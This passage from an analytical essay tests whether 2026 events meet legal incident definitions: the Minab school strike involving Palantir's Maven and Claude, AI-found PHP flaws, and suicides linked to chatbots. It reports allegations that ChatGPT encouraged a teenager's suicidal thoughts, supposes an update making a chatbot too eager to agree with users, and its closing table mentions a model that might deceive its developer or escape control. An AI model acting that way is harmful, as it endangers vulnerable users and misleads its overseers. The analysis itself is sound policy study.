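The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, a military system made by the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek describes press reports, based on accounts from US officials, that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

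Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and said that a human makes the final decision.

The number of deaths is more than twice SB 53's threshold, but at least two other parts of the definition may exclude the strike. One excludes lawful activity of the federal government. A strike that kills children by mistake can be lawful, depending largely on whether the attackers took the precautions that the laws of war require. The public does not yet have the findings that would help answer this.

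If a court found the strike unlawful, the exclusion would no longer apply, but the model would still have to have done something on SB 53's list, which does not include giving advice about conventional weapons. The only clause that might fit covers conduct that would be murder or assault if a human did it, and it applies only if there was no meaningful human oversight.

The fact that a human made the final decision does not prove that the oversight was meaningful. One person approving a thousand targets in 24 hours would have had 86 seconds for each, too little time to check it properly, but 50 officers sharing the work would have had over an hour for each. Planners may also have examined many of the targets before the war. To judge the oversight, an investigator would need to know who approved this target, how long they spent on it and what information they could see.

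Nobody can also tell what Claude contributed to the strike from the death toll, or from the fact that it was part of the system. Claude might have only summarised unrelated documents that day. It might have put the school near the top of a list because the intelligence about the building was years out of date. Or it might have produced one of the warnings that people ignored, in which case it made the strike less likely.

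The EU's AI Act does not apply, because it exempts AI systems used only for military purposes and the strike took place outside the EU. If it did apply, a single death would meet its threshold for harm, and the result would depend on whether the AI "directly or indirectly" led to that death. Under the Commission's draft guidance, the AI was not a cause if officers working by hand would probably have picked the same building from the same outdated records. But without AI, they might not have reached that target on the first day and might have had time to find newer images of it.

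The strike did not come close to destroying most of humanity's expected future, so it is not a catastrophe under a lost-value definition, whatever the AI did. Definitions of existential catastrophe therefore do not help in judging an event like this. An investigator who wants to know whether AI killed these children needs a harm-based definition without California's exclusions.

### The PHP flaws and damage that did not happen

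An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found in audits using OpenAI and Google models, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Word of the flaws leaked early. Many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before websites were repaired, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation.

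People had written the flawed code, and the known use of AI was to help find the flaws so that others could repair them. SB 53's clause on cyberattacks does not apply, since no model is known to have attacked anyone without supervision. The temporary closures and emergency repairs cost money, but mostly in staff time and lost access, which may not count as property damage. The episode does not meet the EU test either, because the audits worked as their users intended and the disruption to websites was reversible.

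The more interesting problem is how to value the damage that people avoided. It depends on what would have happened otherwise, and nobody observed that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mass exploitation would have cost $20 billion. Suppose also that once researchers had reported the flaws, there was a 5% chance that attackers would strike before most sites had installed the fixes. The expected loss was then $1 billion. Two comparisons give opposite results:

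| Without the audits | Chance of mass exploitation | Expected loss | Effect of the audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals with AI search for the same flaws | 30% | $6 billion | $5 billion saved |
| Nobody has such AI, and the flaws stay hidden for years | 2% | $0.4 billion | $0.6 billion added |

The first comparison is fairer for judging the researchers, who could not stop criminals from using AI. The second is closer to what someone judging AI as a whole would want. Marklund and colleagues' baseline value requires the same choice.

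A harm-based definition avoids these guesses by counting only harm that occurred. It therefore leaves out both the $5 billion saved and any narrow escape. Attackers' use of AI to exploit the flaws would be a serious hazard in the OECD's terms. The audits fit that term poorly because they reduced the danger, unless the leak reversed that reduction.

A record of near misses may be more useful if it names the safeguard that worked instead of estimating a dollar amount. Fixes that arrived before a mass attack protected PHP's users. In the British test, a person protected one project by looking at some code and refusing it. That is a much weaker defence, although the possible damage was probably smaller too. Someone could verify both descriptions, unlike the $5 billion figure.

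### Deaths linked to chatbots

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They allege in *Raine v. OpenAI* that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts over several months. OpenAI denied in its answer that it caused his death, and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides.

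These filings contain unproven allegations. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others, so no jury will decide what caused those deaths. There is no official count of deaths linked to chatbots, and death certificates have no standard entry for a conversation with an AI model.

Figures about users also cannot show how many suicides a chatbot causes or prevents. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, then more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The World Health Organization counts over 720,000 suicides a year, or about 9 for every 100,000 people. If a chatbot had a billion users, about 90,000 of them would die by suicide each year at that average rate, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Some would have talked to it in their last days. It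 might also have kept other people alive, and their cases would never reach a court.

A judge or jury can assess causation in a single death better than a statistician can across the total, because a record of the conversation usually survives. California courts ask whether a product was a "substantial factor" in causing harm, which resembles SB 53's requirement that a model "materially contribute". A transcript can show whether the chatbot or the user raised the subject and how the chatbot responded, but it can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

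SB 53 took effect in January 2026, after the deaths in these lawsuits, so applying it to them is only illustrative. The deaths happened in different homes and months, and they could reach the threshold of more than 50 only if they were treated as a single incident. One could argue for this if they shared a cause. If a company released an update that made its chatbot too eager to agree with users, and 60 deaths followed over six months, the release might count as the incident, as the release of a contaminated batch of medicine would.

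The wording of a definition can decide whether linked events count as one. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers and the leaseholder of the World Trade Center disputed whether two aircraft hitting two towers were one "occurrence" or two, with billions of dollars at stake. Juries gave different answers for different insurers, partly because different policy wording applied to them. SB 53's wording leaves open whether the 60 deaths count together, whereas the OECD's would let them.

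But even if 60 deaths counted as one incident, SB 53 would not cover them, because responding badly to a person in crisis is not on its list of conduct. The chatbot has not helped with a weapon or evaded its developer's control. Encouraging a suicide can be a crime, but the only crimes on the list are murder, assault, extortion and theft. If Assembly Bill 1 lowers the threshold to one death and leaves the list unchanged, most of these deaths will still not meet the definition.

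The EU test gives nearly the opposite result, because one death is enough and the harm can be indirect. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which looks like what the Commission calls a malfunction, a system not performing as intended. For deaths in the United States, this result is only illustrative. For a death in the EU, Article 73 would usually not apply, because it covers high-risk systems and an ordinary chatbot is usually not one. But the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk would have to report the death under Article 55 if it reasonably suspected that its model had contributed.

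These deaths are not an existential catastrophe under the lost-value definition, and would not be one even if there were thousands. That would change only with evidence that chatbots were also part of a slow loss of human influence, and a count of suicides would provide very little evidence about that.

### The verdicts

The table gives the verdict in each test, based on the known facts, and the clause or fact that decided it. An asterisk marks a test that is only illustrative because the law did not apply.

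| Event | SB 53 | EU serious incident | Most expected value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| British test, July | No: nobody was injured, and the model did not deceive its developer | No: none of the listed harms* | No |
| OpenAI research model, September | No under the clause on loss of control, which requires injury; the clause on deception depends on the logs | No: none of the listed harms* | No |
| School in Minab, February | No, if the strike was lawful federal activity; otherwise it depends on human oversight and the model's contribution | Yes, if an AI error led to a death, even indirectly* | No |
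| PHP flaws, October | No: no unsupervised attack by a model, and no large property damage | No: the disruption was reversible | No |
| Deaths linked to chatbots | No: none of the listed conduct, and probably no single incident* | Yes, for each death to which a malfunction probably led* | No |
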